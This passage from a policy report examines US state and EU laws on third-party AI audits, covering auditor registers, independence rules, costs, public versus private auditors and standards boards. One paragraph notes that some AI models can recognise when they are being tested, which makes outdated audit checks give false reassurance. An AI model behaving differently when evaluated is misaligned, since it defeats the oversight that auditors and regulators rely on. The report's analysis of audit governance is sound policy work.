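No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The law is a "voluntary flexible framework", according to a California Senate press release. An earlier version, analysed in July in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a separate commission for AI safety standards, but the final law left the work to an existing agency.

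A voluntary scheme can still have some effect through the courts. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court may consider an audit done to a recognised standard, though the audit does not decide the case. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to buy one. As with earlier voluntary audits, the companies most confident of passing will probably volunteer first.

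### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. By 1 January 2029 the same agency must set up a public register, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without being on it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules that registered auditors will have to follow:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. An ordinary fee does not count.
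- They may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.
- Nobody may audit an area for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the past 12 months.
- The report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in the evidence.
- The auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years.

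The second rule would have applied to several of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed, because these auditors rebuilt clients' models and could then have been hired to audit them. The rule on gaps in the evidence would make it harder for a client to present a narrow audit as a full one if the client published the report, which AB 1405 does not require.

An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them apply for a job there as soon as their part in the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes to work at a frontier developer has to wait only a few weeks.

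Registration also proves little about an auditor's competence. Auditors submit a description of their services, their certifications and their standard procedure, and the state publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditors. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow those of their own profession.

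A "covered" audit examines controls or systems needed to comply with state law. Most of the ethics audits in the earlier cases would not meet this definition. An auditor hired to check Larkfield's promise to be "fair, transparent and private" would not need to register if no California law required the controls being checked, even if that auditor had designed the scoring model.

### Virginia's study

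Virginia's HB 797 began as the most ambitious of the schemes for approving auditors. As introduced, it would have let verification organisations apply for a state licence (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026). The version the governor approved on 8 April (FastDemocracy, 2026) only ordered a study.

In *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly asks the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science whether a framework for such organisations is feasible. The commission must consider the risks, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. It examines licensing only if it first recommends a framework. The Act leaves the commission free to recommend nothing, although the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says it must recommend licensing legislation. The coalition, which campaigns for AI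 regulation and advised on the Illinois and California bills, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes well.

Virginia's legislature set aside $25,000 for the work (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). That would pay for less than three weeks of one person's time at the rate AVERI budgeted for its own staff. With this sum, the commission can probably gather existing research but not test whether any verification method works.

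### Public or private auditors

All three states assume that private organisations will do the auditing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out when a government should do it instead. The case for a public auditor is stronger when failures would be severe, when it is unclear how to verify a company's claims, when the auditor needs to see highly sensitive information and when a few companies dominate the market.

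A frontier developer meets all four conditions. Its failures could be severe enough to meet the Illinois definition of a catastrophe. Its models' behaviour is hard to measure, and METR and Anthropic could read the same evidence differently. An auditor has to see secrets that rival companies and foreign governments would like to steal. The market is also concentrated, which makes private auditors dependent on their clients. If six developers share three audit firms equally, each firm has two clients and loses half its income if one leaves.

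Larkfield meets almost none of them. A biased score can seriously harm an applicant, but it will not kill 50 people. An auditor can calculate impact ratios with well-known methods and without access to state secrets. Hiring software has many small developers, so an auditor can survive losing one as a client. A private auditor would therefore be adequate, as long as a public body supervised the auditors and set the rules on evidence. The case would change if Larkfield grew as large as pymetrics, whose software scored more than four million applications. The total harm would then be far greater, even if the harm from each error stayed the same.

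Even at frontier developers, Stein and colleagues would divide the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security, for which other industries have established methods, and run tests that need only a model's outputs. Illinois instead gives the whole audit to a private firm the developer chooses. This is reasonable for documents and internal controls, but a public auditor with security clearance looks like the better choice if an audit depends on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

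Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public auditors. A government would struggle to recruit them on civil service salaries.

### A board to keep the standards current

Someone also has to decide what a good audit involves. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that publishing standards is not enough and can do harm, because organisations produce inconsistent standards that companies ignore and that soon fall behind the technology. They propose a permanent board to develop and keep revising auditing methods, as comparable bodies do in accounting and in industries such as aviation. The board would also have auditors examine how a company develops its systems, as well as the finished product.

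A fixed standard can become outdated. For example, some models can recognise who is testing them, and an auditor who followed an old instruction to look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning would now get a false sense of security. A board could withdraw the instruction within months, whereas a legislature might take years.

But frequent changes to the board's standards make results harder to compare. If a developer passes in 2028 and fails in 2029, readers need to know whether the company or the test has changed. Auditors could apply both versions for a year, at extra cost. The larger danger is that companies will dominate the board, since they employ most of the experts and can spare them for meetings. California's working groups will face this problem from the start. Requiring engineers from rival companies to take part might help a little, because each company has a reason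 to object to a rule that favours another. However, all of the companies may prefer an easy audit.

SB 813 partly provides the kind of board that Manheim and colleagues propose, since the agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as technology and best practice change. But the agency is a general government body with many other duties, and the commission in the earlier version of the bill would have been closer to their proposal. Illinois has no equivalent, so its auditors must find "best practices" themselves. In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

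### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach to Illinois. It classes hiring software, among many other uses of AI, as high-risk and requires risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. Most developers of high-risk systems check their own compliance and sign a declaration. The main exceptions are some biometric systems, and products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws that rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

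A convincing audit needs both criteria and a checker from outside the company. European law supplies the criteria but leaves the checking to the company. If Larkfield were in Europe, it could not lower the standard by writing a weaker promise, but it could decide in its own favour whenever the evidence was ambiguous. Illinois requires an outside checker but lets the company write the criteria, so a developer there can choose ones that are easy to meet.

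The European duties have also not begun. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Clients who hired auditors in 2022 to prepare for the AI Act will have waited more than five years for these rules to apply.

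### Bills that would go further

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
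- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Stein and colleagues recommend, because its evaluators would work for the state. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

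California may also add to its voluntary scheme. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. On 7 December, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that a bill called the Assure Act would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. If the bill passed, developers could no longer end outside evaluators' access by withdrawing an invitation like the one Anthropic gave METR.

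### Cost and the smaller firms

Audits cost money that a company could spend on safety itself. A team of 30 auditors would cost about $14 million a year at AVERI's rate. That is 2.8% of revenue for a developer that only just met the Illinois threshold, and 0.14% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. A complaint about the cost is harder to take seriously from the larger company. The smaller one might reasonably complain, though its audit should also need fewer people.

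Governments also have to pay to administer these laws. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 version of the auditor register would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Illinois divides its administrative costs among the large developers so that taxpayers don't bear them. California will charge the auditors, which could hurt the smaller ones. If fees had to raise $5 million and 20 firms registered, each would owe $250,000. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a university team like the one that audited pymetrics could not. The state could scale the fee to an auditor's income or pay part of the cost itself.

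In the talk *CA bills on AI auditing*, Sarah Cen (2026) asked how such laws would affect small businesses. The laws would have very little immediate effect on small developers, because Illinois exempts them and California's SB 813 is voluntary. But they could still affect these developers indirectly if large customers began to expect an audit from a recognised organisation. Larkfield might then lose a contract to a competitor that could afford an audit, even if Larkfield's software was fairer.

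Small developers may also benefit. Larkfield would learn more from the published audit of its language model's supplier than it could discover by itself, though only about catastrophic risks. Illinois does not require the auditor to check how the model treats job applicants, which is what Larkfield most needs to know.

### Leaks and the shortage of auditors

Each outsider who sees a frontier developer's secrets is one more person who could lose or sell them. The Illinois rules on reading documents at the company's premises address much of this risk, and thousands of the company's own employees already have access to some of the same material. But California will expect registered auditors to keep the evidence for their results for ten years. A developer that wanted one audit to serve both states would have to let the auditor keep copies, or store the evidence itself and guarantee access to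 it. A sealed archive on the developer's premises might both protect the secrets and preserve the evidence, if a regulator held one of the keys.

More money or better security will not solve the shortage of auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want. If a state requires audits before there are enough competent auditors, less competent firms will do them, and their reports will carry legal authority.

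The late start dates partly address this problem. Illinois has given auditors about 18 months to recruit and train, and a firm can hire in 2027 knowing it will have paying clients in 2028, which it couldn't count on in a voluntary market. California's rule on former employees removes few people from the pool of auditors, since it keeps them only from auditing their own past work, and only for a year. An engineer who leaves one frontier developer can audit another the next day.

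Illinois will require its first audits a year before California's register of auditors opens, and just as California is due to finish its criteria for verification organisations. For most of 2028, neither developers choosing an auditor nor the officials who receive the reports will have an official list of qualified firms to consult. Illinois could reduce the risk of poor audits by asking a few outside experts to review the first year's audits and publish their findings, including which firms did the work badly.
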